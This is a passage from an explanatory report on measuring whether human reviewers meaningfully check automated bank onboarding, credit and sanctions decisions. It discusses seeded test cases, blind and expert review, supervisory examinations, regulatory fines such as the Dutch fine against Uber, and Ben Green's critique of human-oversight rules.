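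Judging individual reviewers takes the most data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is how much of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences in performance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the individual. They found that, on average over the four years, reaching 0.7 took 125 projected images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose over time because most screeners were getting high scores, which made them harder to tell apart.

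In the earlier staffing example, each reviewer handled 1,200 cases a month. If the bank made 2.9% of them test cases, as the airport did, each reviewer would see about 35 test cases a month, or 104 a quarter, and spend about three and a half hours a month on them. If bank reviews were like baggage screening, one quarter's results might be just enough to justify offering a reviewer extra training, but they would not justify cutting her bonus.

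### Accepted and refused applicants

An overall catch rate can hide very different treatment of applicants. Suppose 30 of the 60 seeded cases were wrong acceptances and 30 were wrong refusals, and reviewers caught 28 of the acceptances (93%) but only 20 of the refusals (67%). The total is still 48. Review would protect the bank fairly well against criminals, but it would protect people like Haddadi much less well against wrong refusal. That is the pattern to expect if reviewers mainly fear blame for letting someone in.

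The ICO found this kind of imbalance in recruitment. Employers used software that rated job applicants red, amber or green, and said that managers reviewed the ratings. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the manager looks properly at the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded the manager was rubber-stamping the rejections, even though other candidates in the same process received a meaningful review.

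A bank should report every measure separately for proposed acceptances and proposed refusals. An average across both groups, such as four minutes per file, might look respectable even if reviewers spent much less time on one of them. The software's error rate probably differs between the groups too, so even equally careful reviewers would have different override rates for each.

### Reviewing without the software's answer

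Seeded cases test whether reviewers catch errors the bank thought of. Blind review can show how much the machine's output influences reviewers on real files. The Dutch draft suggests regularly having reviewers make a decision entirely without the algorithm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording how often reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's, and how often the two judgements differ.

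Suppose a bank randomly assigns each proposed refusal to a reviewer who sees the system's recommendation or to a blind reviewer who doesn't. Reviewers who see the recommendation agree with it in 96% of files, and blind reviewers reach the same answer in 88%. Apart from chance, the eight-point gap is the effect of showing the recommendation. We can't tell from the gap whether that effect is good, because the recommendation may have steered some reviewers away from a wrong answer.

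Reviewers can guess a hidden recommendation if the bank sends them only proposed refusals, so the blind files must include proposed acceptances as well. A reviewer may also look up the score in another system, or enter a careless first answer because she expects to correct it later. To discourage this, the bank can lock the score until she has answered and sometimes treat the first answer as final in fictional cases.

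Reviewers should also examine a random sample of files that the software did not flag. These files may contain a type of fraud that the software misses and the bank doesn't know about, so nobody could have deliberately included it in a seeded case. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, even when the AI detected every error it was assumed to be able to detect. Adding ordinary review, which also covered unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

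At a bank, wrong acceptances may be so rare that a sample finds none. By the rule of three, if 300 sampled files contain no errors, up to 1% of acceptances could still be wrong. With 2,000 files, that limit falls to 0.15%, or 135 people among 90,000 automatic acceptances. A manager could make the results look better by sampling only straightforward files, so someone outside the review team should draw the sample. In its toolkit, the ICO expects firms to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan.

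Sampling like this measures review but does not replace it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough for meaningful involvement because some decisions are never checked.

### Having an expert check the reviewer

A second review by an expert provides a reference answer for real files, and lets the bank estimate everything that the override rate leaves out. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 refusals in a quarter. Reviewers confirm 9,600 and override 400. Experts then re-examine 200 randomly chosen files from each group:

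| | Files | Errors in the expert sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that reviewers confirmed | 9,600 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 384 wrong refusals |
| Refusals that reviewers overrode | 400 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 wrong acceptances |

The other 360 overrides were correct. The software therefore proposed about 744 wrong refusals, and *e* is 7.4%. Reviewers overturned 360 of them, so *h* is 48%. They also overturned 40 of the 9,256 correct refusals, so *f* is 0.4%. Review helps, reducing the number of wrong decisions from 744 to 424, but reviewers miss about half of the wrong refusals.

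The estimate of *h* is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the eight errors found among the confirmed refusals. The 95% interval for that 4% error rate runs from about 2% to 8%, and that range alone means *h* could be anywhere between 33% and 65%. The bank would learn more by checking extra confirmed refusals than extra overrides. If it checked only overrides, it would never find the 384 people whom reviewers wrongly refused.

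The expert should not know what the reviewer decided, since people anchor on each other's answers too. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory in Texas, introduced this practice for firearms evidence, which a second analyst examines without knowing the first analyst's findings. Experts can still be wrong, and they may share the bank's habits or want to please the same manager as the reviewer. Having two experts judge some of the files independently would show how often they disagree.

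### Time, clicks and written reasons

After the override rate, activity records are the easiest evidence to collect. They can show that a review did not happen. If a reviewer confirmed Haddadi's refusal after eleven seconds without opening the sanctions entry, she cannot have compared the birth dates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

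The records are much weaker as proof that a review did happen. Reviewers who know that the bank measures time can leave a file open while doing something else, and those who know that it counts clicks can open every document without reading any. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of six minutes could include hundreds of ten-second confirmations and a few very long investigations. It is more useful to count the files that reviewers closed without opening the evidence needed to decide them.

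Written reasons can show whether the reviewer understood the case. The ICO's toolkit expects firms to log overrides and the reasons for them. An auditor can test a reason by asking whether it would fit the next file in the queue equally well. "Reviewed, no concerns" could appear in any file, while "Born 1991, listed person born 1968, different nationality" could hardly be about anyone but Haddadi.

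Reviewers can copy a good written reason from a similar case, and a language model can write a specific and convincing one in seconds, so it helps to compare the reasons with the activity log. If a reviewer writes that she compared the birth dates, but the log has no record of her opening the sanctions entry, either the case file displayed both dates or she made up the comparison.

### Complaints and later outcomes

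The Dutch draft calls for organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. But counting these is a poor way to measure review. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, some people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them.

Suppose that 60 of the 9,600 refused applicants appeal and 30 succeed. The expert sample suggested that 384 refusals were wrong, so appeals would have corrected fewer than one in ten of them. The 50% success rate can't be applied to all refusals either, since people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. A bank can reduce the number of complaints by making the form hard to find, and the number it upholds by asking the original reviewer to judge them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends also testing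 whether people can use the process, measuring how long it takes and how often the same problem recurs, and checking that a different person re-examines the case.

Later outcomes are more informative for accepted customers. If a customer turns out to have used a stolen identity, the bank can check whether the software or the reviewer could have noticed. This evidence arrives late, and it is incomplete because successful criminals may never be caught. A loan default does not prove that the decision to lend was wrong. Among borrowers with a 5% risk of default, one in 20 can be expected to default even if the lender judged all of them correctly.

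### When nobody knows whether a refusal was right

The bank can't see how the people it refuses would have behaved as customers, so it can't measure wrongful refusals by looking at the customers it has. Expert review only partly solves this, since the experts read the same file as the original reviewer and may be missing the same facts.

For identity and sanctions checks, more evidence could often show whether a refusal was correct. The bank could invite a random sample of refused applicants to send another document and have someone new decide. If it invites 200 people, 120 reply, and 18 of those prove to be honest applicants it should have accepted, then at least 9% of the sample was wrongly refused. If all 80 people who did not reply were also honest, the figure would be 49%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting 15% (18 of 120), because people who know they are criminals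 and people who have already found another bank are less likely to reply.

A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. With the earlier margin of €100 and loss of €900, applicants with a 12% risk of default would cost the lender €20 each on average, so 200 such loans would cost about €4,000. That is cheap for information the lender cannot get any other way. But the lender should keep the loans small and exclude people who clearly cannot afford the debt, because a default would harm them too. Sanctions alerts cannot be tested this way, because the law forbids serving a true match.

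Differences between reviewers can also suggest whether some refuse too many applicants. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned proposed refusals. The strict one accepts 40 of the applicants and the lenient one accepts 120. If the lenient reviewer's customers later cause no more trouble than the strict reviewer's, the strict one has probably refused about 80 people whom the bank could have accepted. This comparison works only if assignment is random, and it means very little if the lenient reviewer gets the easier files.

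### Keeping the tests realistic and safe

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may do so in open proficiency tests, which could inflate their accuracy. Reviewers can know that the bank runs tests, as the airport screeners did, as long as they can't tell which cases are tests.

The Houston laboratory has shown that this is feasible. Its staff studied how real evidence arrived in each department, then created test cases to match. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 blind samples, of which analysts completed 901 and identified 51 as tests (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Analysts may have recognised other tests without saying so. At a bank, reviewers might recognise a fictional applicant from an empty credit history, a nonexistent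 address or a passport picture that a colleague has already seen. The bank could let reviewers report suspected tests without penalty, and exclude those they recognise from the results.

The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, as it did in the Polish job centres. Much depends on how the bank uses the results. If it first uses them to fix screens, staffing and training, and promptly tells reviewers what they missed, reviewers get feedback that most of them never receive. Reviewers who are punished for a single missed case will probably start to refuse or refer more honest applicants whose files look unusual.

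Tests must not harm real applicants either. If a bank attached a false "refuse" recommendation to a genuine application and the reviewer confirmed it, a real person would be denied an account because of the test. Fictional applicants are safer. Airports avoid a similar risk by having screeners examine the bag again without the fictional item. If a bank does alter the output for a real applicant, it should stop the decision before it takes effect and have someone reconsider the file with the correct output. This should be rare, because the applicant still has to wait longer.

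The bank must also keep fictional cases out of other systems, so that no one reports an invented fraudster to the authorities or a shared fraud database. The ICO's toolkit warns that reviewers' actions can introduce errors into an AI system's future decisions. A bank that trains its model on past decisions should therefore remove the fictional cases first.

### What to report each quarter

Six measures would be enough for a useful quarterly report. The bank should give counts as well as percentages so that its board or a supervisor who inspects it can judge how certain the percentages are. The examples use the invented figures above and a few new ones.

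| Measure | Example for proposed refusals | Example for proposed acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, with a 95% interval | 20 of 30: 67% (49% to 81%) | 28 of 30: 93% (79% to 98%) |
| Wrong decisions before and after review, from blind expert checks | 7.4% before, 4.2% after | No errors in 300 files: below about 1% |
| Right outputs overturned, from the same checks | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Agreement with the software in blind and ordinary review | 88% blind, 96% ordinary | 97% blind, 99% ordinary |
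| Files closed without opening the deciding evidence | 3% | 11% |
| Appeals and later outcomes | 60 appeals from 9,600 refusals, 30 upheld | 4 stolen identities discovered, 3 of them visible in the file |

The override rate can appear beside these figures as background. In this example, reviewers override 4% of proposed refusals, but that rate alone would not show that they miss about half of the wrong refusals.

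## How supervisors examine firms and what they have found

Supervisors usually examine a firm long after its reviewers have made their decisions. They have to work out from documents, records and conversations whether the reviewers understood the software's outputs, challenged them by checking the facts, and could override them when they were wrong. Few authorities have examined all three. Most published cases concern software that decided without human involvement, refusals that nobody explained properly, or screening that missed names on a list.

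### What examiners look at

In its guide to AI audits, the ICO lists human review as one of 13 areas an audit may cover. It agrees on the areas with the firm in advance, so an audit can leave out human review. Most of these audits are voluntary, but the ICO can compel a firm to accept one. It chooses firms partly based on complaints and reported breaches.

Before a visit, ICO auditors read the firm's policies, technical specifications, training modules and impact assessments, and may ask for performance figures. They then interview staff, walk through the process, look at selected examples and, where appropriate, test controls. They can use screen sharing to watch work as it happens. The ICO warns that a visit of three to five days cannot be conclusive. It publishes only an executive summary, so outsiders rarely learn what the auditors saw reviewers do.

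For *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), the FCA drew on assessments of more than 150 firms since February 2022. It read customer files, analysed firms' annual financial crime returns and their reports of suspected breaches, and tested their screening software.

| Material | Understanding | Challenge | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and impact assessments | What the firm expects reviewers to know, but not what they do know | Which checks the firm requires, but not whether anyone makes them | Who may override and whose approval they need, but not whether anyone does |
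| Training records | What the course covered and how staff scored, but not whether they can apply it | Very little, unless the course included wrong outputs | Whether staff learned the procedure, but not whether they feel safe using it |
| Interviews | Whether a reviewer can explain a score in her own words | How she says she works, but not how she does | Whether she finds overriding difficult or risky, if she is willing to admit it |
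| Walk-throughs | Whether she can interpret the screen | Whether she can check a file properly while someone watches, but not whether she normally does | Whether the button works and how many steps it takes |
| Sampled files | Whether her written reasons fit the output, if she wrote them herself | Whether the evidence supports the result | Which wrong outputs she corrected or missed, but not always why |
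| System logs | Almost nothing | Which evidence she opened and for how long, but not whether she considered it | How often she overrode and in which direction, but not whether she was right |

Suppose examiners visit Haddadi's bank. The policy requires reviewers to compare birth dates and allows them to override any recommendation. In the walk-through, an experienced reviewer compares the dates, explains the face score and spends 14 minutes on the file. But in the previous month's log, the median time for a confirmed refusal is 11 seconds. An examiner who saw only the policy and the walk-through would probably be satisfied, but the log shows that the bank seldom does a proper review, even though it knows how.

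The bank also has some control over what examiners see. In an ICO audit, the organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors, and it will naturally put forward its best people. Examiners can reduce this problem by picking files from the log themselves and asking to speak to whoever decided them. They should ask staff about overrides without managers present, since those who fear punishment for correcting the software, as the Polish job centre advisers did, are unlikely to say so otherwise.

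Sampled files come closest to showing all three abilities, but the samples are often small. In the earlier example, reviewers were wrong in 4% of the refusals they confirmed. A sample of 50 confirmed refusals would contain two wrong ones on average, and about one such sample in eight would contain none. The files may also contain too little information to judge the review. In its file reviews, the FCA found poor audit trails, missing customer data and little corroboration of what customers had told the firm. If a file gives no reason for a decision, the reviewer may still have had one, but the firm can't show it.

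According to Irwin Mitchell's *FCA review highlights gaps in financial crime controls*, 18% of firms in one FCA review had no formal quality assurance for anti-money-laundering work such as onboarding and alerts. At those firms, a supervisor sampling reviewers' decisions may be the first to check them independently.

### Supervisors test software but not reviewers

No financial supervisor is publicly known to test a firm's reviewers with seeded cases. The FCA's sanctions screening tests are the closest equivalent, but they test the software rather than the reviewers. AML Analytics (2026), a company that sells such tests, reports that 90% of alerts identified the right sanctioned party when the name matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling differed slightly. These are shares of alerts, so they do not directly show how many listed people the software missed.

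At some firms, the software raised no alert for one-word names, names containing digits or names that exceeded a character limit, according to A-Team Insight. The FCA had found similar gaps in 2023. Comsure's *FCA assessment of SANCTION SCREENING systems and controls in financial services firms* reports that some systems could not generate alerts for certain names on the UK's own list, and that several firms did not understand how their screening tools were calibrated. Reviewers at those firms could hardly have known which names the software would probably miss.

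Other official work on planted errors also leaves reviewers out. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with hidden money-laundering patterns, which firms can use to test detection software. The mystery shopping in the ICO's audit toolkit is also for firms to do themselves.

Reading past files is a poor substitute for a seeded test because true matches are rare. Among firms that reported automated or repeat screening in 2024–25, 95% had identified no true sanctions match among their clients since 2022. An examiner could read every closed alert at one of these firms and never see a reviewer recognise a listed person, perhaps because the firm had no such customers or because its reviewers dismissed the alerts.

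The FCA found that poor alert handling by reviewers sometimes led firms to dismiss true matches and to move frozen assets by accident. In one case, a payment bounced back to a retail bank shortly after the person who had sent it came under UK sanctions. Because the notification lacked information and staff handled the alert badly, the bank returned the money to the sender instead of freezing it. It discovered the mistake only through a later monitoring alert.

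These findings rely heavily on firms' reports of suspected sanctions breaches, so they concern people the firms should have stopped. Refusing Haddadi because of a false match would not breach sanctions, so the bank would have nothing to report. A supervisor would have to sample refusals to find such cases.

### The ICO's review of employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is the most direct published examination of whether human review is meaningful, but it concerns recruitment, not finance. It draws on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers about their use of automation, held between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO collected evidence on how they used the tools but stresses that this was not an audit or investigation.

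Its main finding was that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most believed their tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers normally had to look at the scores on a dashboard and manually choose which candidates advanced, which the employers considered meaningful involvement.

The ICO disagreed because it often saw signs that managers were rubber-stamping low scores, as described earlier. In some cases they did not intervene at all. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

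The ICO also does not accept that managers and technical specialists provide meaningful human review by helping to configure the scoring models, as they often do. They do that work long before anyone applies and cannot use it to change a particular outcome. If the same reasoning applied to the EU's new anti-money-laundering rule, having people approve the thresholds would not count as human intervention in each decision.

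The ICO had to examine employers as well as software companies to find out how employers used suitability scores. In its earlier work on developers, it had noted that employers could use the scores to make decisions, even though many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools for this. The employers' evidence suggested that this was happening. A financial supervisor would similarly need to examine how a bank uses a fraud score, as well as the supplier's instructions.

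The ICO did not say how many of the employers in its review lacked meaningful human review, and "likely" is weaker than a finding after an investigation. The employers who volunteered may have been unusually confident about their practices, in which case the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO did not plant errors, so its review is better evidence that managers failed to look at candidates than of how well they judged those they did look at.

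Recruitment also differs from onboarding because an employer with one vacancy has to reject almost everyone. A manager therefore has some reason to stop reading applications once she has found enough good candidates. A bank can accept every suitable applicant, so it has less excuse for neglecting those its software recommends refusing.

The method still applies to banks because it mostly involves comparing a firm's account of its review with what reviewers do with cases at each end of the ranking. Examiners could compare how long reviewers spend on proposed acceptances and refusals, which documents they open, and what reasons they give. They could probably use the bank's systems to do this for thousands of cases instead of relying on interviews.

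### Uber and the complete absence of review

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. Complaints from 171 French drivers had led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

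According to the authority, Uber made solely automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Its software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

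The authorities have disclosed very little about their evidence on human involvement. France's data protection authority, CNIL, took part in the checks and the analysis of evidence. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", but does not identify the logs, files or interviews that supported that conclusion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority published neither the number of drivers affected nor how much of the fine was for each violation.

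Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review (Toby Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

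According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber also said that the Dutch authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that the company's safeguards include human reviews and appeals. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped, but it has not published an assessment of the new reviews. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

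A complete absence of human intervention is much easier to judge than weak review. The authority did not have to decide how long a reviewer should spend on a driver's file, what they needed to understand, or how often they should disagree with the software. If the court hearing the appeal accepts that people took part in the permanent deactivations, it may have to consider these questions.

For banks, the temporary deactivations may be more relevant. Blocking a driver on suspicion of fraud resembles blocking Haddadi's account until a reviewer clears her four days later. The authority treated Uber's temporary blocks as significant even though, according to Uber, they were usually brief. The public accounts do not give the length of the blocks, so banks cannot infer from the decision how short a block must be to count as insignificant. But the decision suggests that a bank should not assume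 a block is insignificant merely because a person will lift it later.

Supervisors that choose which firms to examine mainly from complaints, like those from the French drivers, will probably miss a good deal of nominal review, because many people do not know they have a right to human intervention. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware of this right, according to PPC Land.

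### Unexplained credit card refusals in Germany

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for mishandling automated decisions. Software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit, according to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them the information the GDPR requires. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced substantially because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

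No person took part in these refusals. However, the authority fined the company for its inadequate explanations, and its announcement contains no finding that the lack of a reviewer was itself unlawful. Clyde & Co also identifies the breach as the company's failure to explain the logic of its decisions. The fine is therefore a warning about transparency and sets no standard for human review.

A similar case in Berlin shows how poor explanations can undermine review. A bank's software refused a man's credit card application, and the bank did not tell him which criteria led to the refusal. Without reasons specific to his case, he could not meaningfully contest the decision, according to the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit (2023), the city's data protection authority. The authority fined the bank €300,000, as reported in the National Centre for Personal Data Protection's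 *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank* (the title mistakes the Berlin authority for a federal one).

In the Berlin case, the authority's finding concerned what the customer could learn about the software's refusal, not what the bank's staff understood. It is plausible, though, that a bank unable to explain the refusal to the applicant may also have been unable to explain it to a reviewer. If so, an employee who heard his appeal would have had little to check.

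### An account refused over a US sanctions list

The EU Court of Justice ruled on 11 June 2026 in *LH v OTP banka*, a case about a true sanctions match. In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused to open a basic payment account for LH because he was on the list of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. He had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and neither the United Nations, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The bank told him its system did not allow it to open the account, according to Skadden's *European Court of Justice* (2026).

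In *Banking services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that being on a foreign list does not automatically prevent a bank from accepting a customer. The bank must assess the customer's individual risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, and may treat the listing as one factor. It may refuse the customer a basic account only if it concludes that it cannot manage the risk effectively through measures proportionate to its nature and size. The Slovenian court must now decide the dispute in line with this ruling.

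In Haddadi's case, the reviewer first has to establish whether she is the listed woman. If she is, the reviewer still has to use judgment. For example, if she were only on a US list, the bank could not refuse her a basic account on that ground alone.

The ruling requires the bank to assess each person individually but does not expressly require a human to do it. A bank could argue that sufficiently detailed software can make this assessment, although other rules may still require human intervention. A fixed rule that rejects everyone on the list would not count as an individual assessment, nor would an employee repeating that the system will not open the account. The Court did not investigate whether the bank's staff could have overridden the system.

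In *Tonzip Maritime v 2Rivers*, the English Commercial Court considered a shipowner's refusal to handle cargo for a Russian company after screening alerts suggested the company was linked to a sanctioned person. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, the court found the refusal speculative. There was no evidence that the person controlled the company in practice, and the shipowner had not properly considered documents on that point.

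*Tonzip* was a contract dispute between businesses, not a supervisory case. But the judges reconstructed what the firm knew and asked whether it justified the decision, as an examiner can do with a sampled file. They criticised how weakly people had challenged the alerts. Those people had relevant documents as well as the alerts, but inferred too much from the alerts.

### Penalties for screening and monitoring

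Financial supervisors' largest recent penalties in this area were mostly for software that checked too few names or transactions, or for controls that could not keep up with growth. The table includes some failures after onboarding because the same compliance staff often handle alerts raised during and after onboarding.

| Bank and penalty | Failure of software, data or coverage | What the case reveals about reviewers |
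|---|---|---|
| Starling, a UK digital bank: almost £29 million | From 2017, it screened customers against only a fraction of the full sanctions list. It noticed in January 2023. | Very little, since reviewers could not assess alerts that the software never raised |
| Monzo, a UK digital bank: £21 million | Its controls did not keep up as it grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022. | Individual reviews were not the main issue |
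| Metro Bank, a UK retail bank: £16.7 million | Its system failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion, and had incomplete data. | Alert handling was also inadequate |
| bunq, a Dutch online bank: €2.6 million | The reported findings mainly concern what happened after the software raised alerts. | Staff investigated possible crimes inadequately and followed up alerts poorly |

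Mason Hayes & Curran describe all of these cases except Monzo's, which comes from The Payments Association's *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter*. The Dutch central bank's case against bunq offers the clearest criticism of human work. Even that criticism concerns the monitoring of existing customers and the risk of letting crime through, so it does not show whether staff could have accepted an applicant the software had marked for refusal.

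Bunq reportedly objected to the fine and said it used the most advanced technology. It had won a court case against the central bank in 2022 over a ban on using AI for anti-money-laundering monitoring. The ruling and the fine are compatible, because a bank may be entitled to use AI and still fail to investigate what the software finds.

Better reviewers at Starling would have made almost no difference to the names missing from its screening. Someone who examined a sample of its closed alerts might even have concluded that review worked well. A supervisor therefore has to test separately whether screening covers the names it should before relying on the quality of individual reviews.

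The EBA has reported that more than half of the serious failures in its supervisory database involved improper use of compliance software, which it blamed on poor expertise and oversight. Improper use could include a badly configured system as well as an employee who trusts its output too much, so the figure does not measure how often human review fails.

The penalties also add to a bank's reasons to prefer refusing applicants. Starling was fined almost £29 million for inadequate screening, while the Hamburg company paid €492,000 for failing to explain refusals. The cases differ in scale and law, so the amounts do not measure how seriously authorities take each kind of harm. Still, a compliance manager who compares them will probably worry more about accepting one listed person than about rejecting many honest applicants.

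### Which abilities authorities have tested

Authorities have mostly inferred how well reviewers understand machine outputs from training records, procedures and the firm's general knowledge of its software. The FCA's 2023 findings on calibration are more direct, but they concern what firms knew, not individual reviewers. No authority appears to have published results from asking a representative group of reviewers to interpret these outputs.

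Supervisors have examined more directly whether reviewers challenge automated outputs, though usually after the event. The ICO looked at whether managers considered low-scoring candidates, and the Dutch central bank criticised how bunq's staff investigated alerts. The FCA found true matches that firms had wrongly dismissed. These findings come from real work, but they do not measure how often reviewers would catch a wrong output under controlled conditions.

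Authorities assess overrides mainly through policies, escalation routes and logs. The dismissed sanctions matches show that staff can overrule software alerts and sometimes do so wrongly. No comparable published test checks whether a reviewer can overturn a wrong refusal and get the applicant accepted. Haddadi's case depends on that ability, but a supervisor could pass her bank without having seen anyone use it.

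## Whether rules should rely on human review

Most of the rules described so far assume that a competent reviewer with enough time and authority will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, rejects that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He wrote about governments but thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere.

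He argues that people cannot reliably do the checking that these rules assign to them, and that by assuming they can, the rules make flawed systems look acceptable. He concludes that institutions should have to show, before they use a system, that both the system and its human oversight work.

### Can people do the job?

Green cites cases in which people trusted software too much and others in which they were wrong to override it. Police in London believed that a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often detained defendants whom software had recommended releasing before trial. The experiments on automation bias described earlier raise similar doubts about human review. Green also draws on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge to explain why checking is hard: organisations install software because it outperforms people, then ask the same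 people to check it.

One reply is that these reviews failed because organisations designed them badly. The FCA's experiment on credit decisions supports this, since the type of explanation affected how many faulty refusals people challenged. Green accepts that better design will probably help but says it is an open question how much. He also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors. Human review can therefore work, but a bank that relies on this reply still has to show that its own review does.

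The other reply is that reviewers may know things the software does not. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a person has to predict better than a statistical model. Lina Haddadi's reviewer has two birth dates that the software never compared, so she does not have to predict anything.

Green would answer that the bank should add birth dates to the software, and he would be right about Haddadi's sanctions alert. But nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, such as the severance payment that made a German borrower look as if he had no income. The first step of the argument is therefore stronger for fraud and credit scores, where reviewers mostly second-guess a prediction, than where reviewers can check a fact or ask for a missing one.

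### Does review make bad software acceptable?

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any decision serves no purpose. In his view, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use.

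Human review can also shift blame from an automated system to the people who review its results. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed poor investigative work.

The EDPS reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 paper on human oversight, which lists 12 mistaken assumptions:

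- **About the technology:** systems will stay within the conditions they were designed for, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About how people and technology interact:
  - automation does not influence human judgement;
  - a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
  - reviewers have the authority to decide;
  - people and machines work better together;
  - reviewers have adequate means to override;
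  - explanations improve oversight;
  - oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
- **About people:** reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

The paper uses IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of the belief that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. Watson sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers counted on doctors to catch the errors. But many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

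These cases show that human review can lend credibility to bad software, but not how often it does or what would happen if rules did not require review. Banks automate onboarding because it is fast and cheap, so many would presumably use the same software without a reviewer. Reviewers can also expose bad software, for example by reporting that one sanctions entry has caused 50 false matches. The claim that review lends credibility to bad software is therefore more convincing as a warning to supervisors than as an argument against requiring review. Supervisors should not accept the presence of a reviewer as evidence that the software works.

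The EDPS treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. It recommends adding institutional checks, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and would prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, however good the reviewers are.

### Proof before use

Green would have an agency justify each system in writing. It would first ask whether the system is acceptable in principle, since he thinks some uses, such as face recognition by police, should be banned outright. For the rest, the balance between people and software would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. The onboarding examples here are new:

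| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy software** | Mostly or only software: comparing two exact birth dates | Mostly or only people, with software where tests show it helps: lending to someone with an unusual income |
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mostly or only people, with software where tests show it helps: matching names by spelling alone | Only people: deciding whether a refugee's substitute papers are good enough |

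If people are to work with software, the agency would have to test how they perform together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before it could use the system. He models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

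This last stage would be hard to apply to a bank. A public report on its fraud thresholds would help fraudsters, and customers do not elect its board. A financial supervisor could review the report confidentially instead, but the supervisor would need staff who can judge the experiments, and applicants would have to trust the supervisor's verdict.

Tests also go out of date. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, reports that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since work on the review began in late 2025. If a bank replaces the model that writes its case summaries, reviewers who caught 80% of planted errors before may catch fewer afterwards, so the bank would have to repeat at least part of the test after every major change.

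Even a valid test only measures how reviewers perform across many cases. A bank could pass with reviewers who catch 90% of wrong decisions, and the applicants affected by the other 10% would still need a way to object. Requiring firms to prove that review works before they use it cannot replace a remedy for individuals, but it would give firms a reason to check whether their reviewers catch any errors, which most rules now let them assume.

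### From operator to observer

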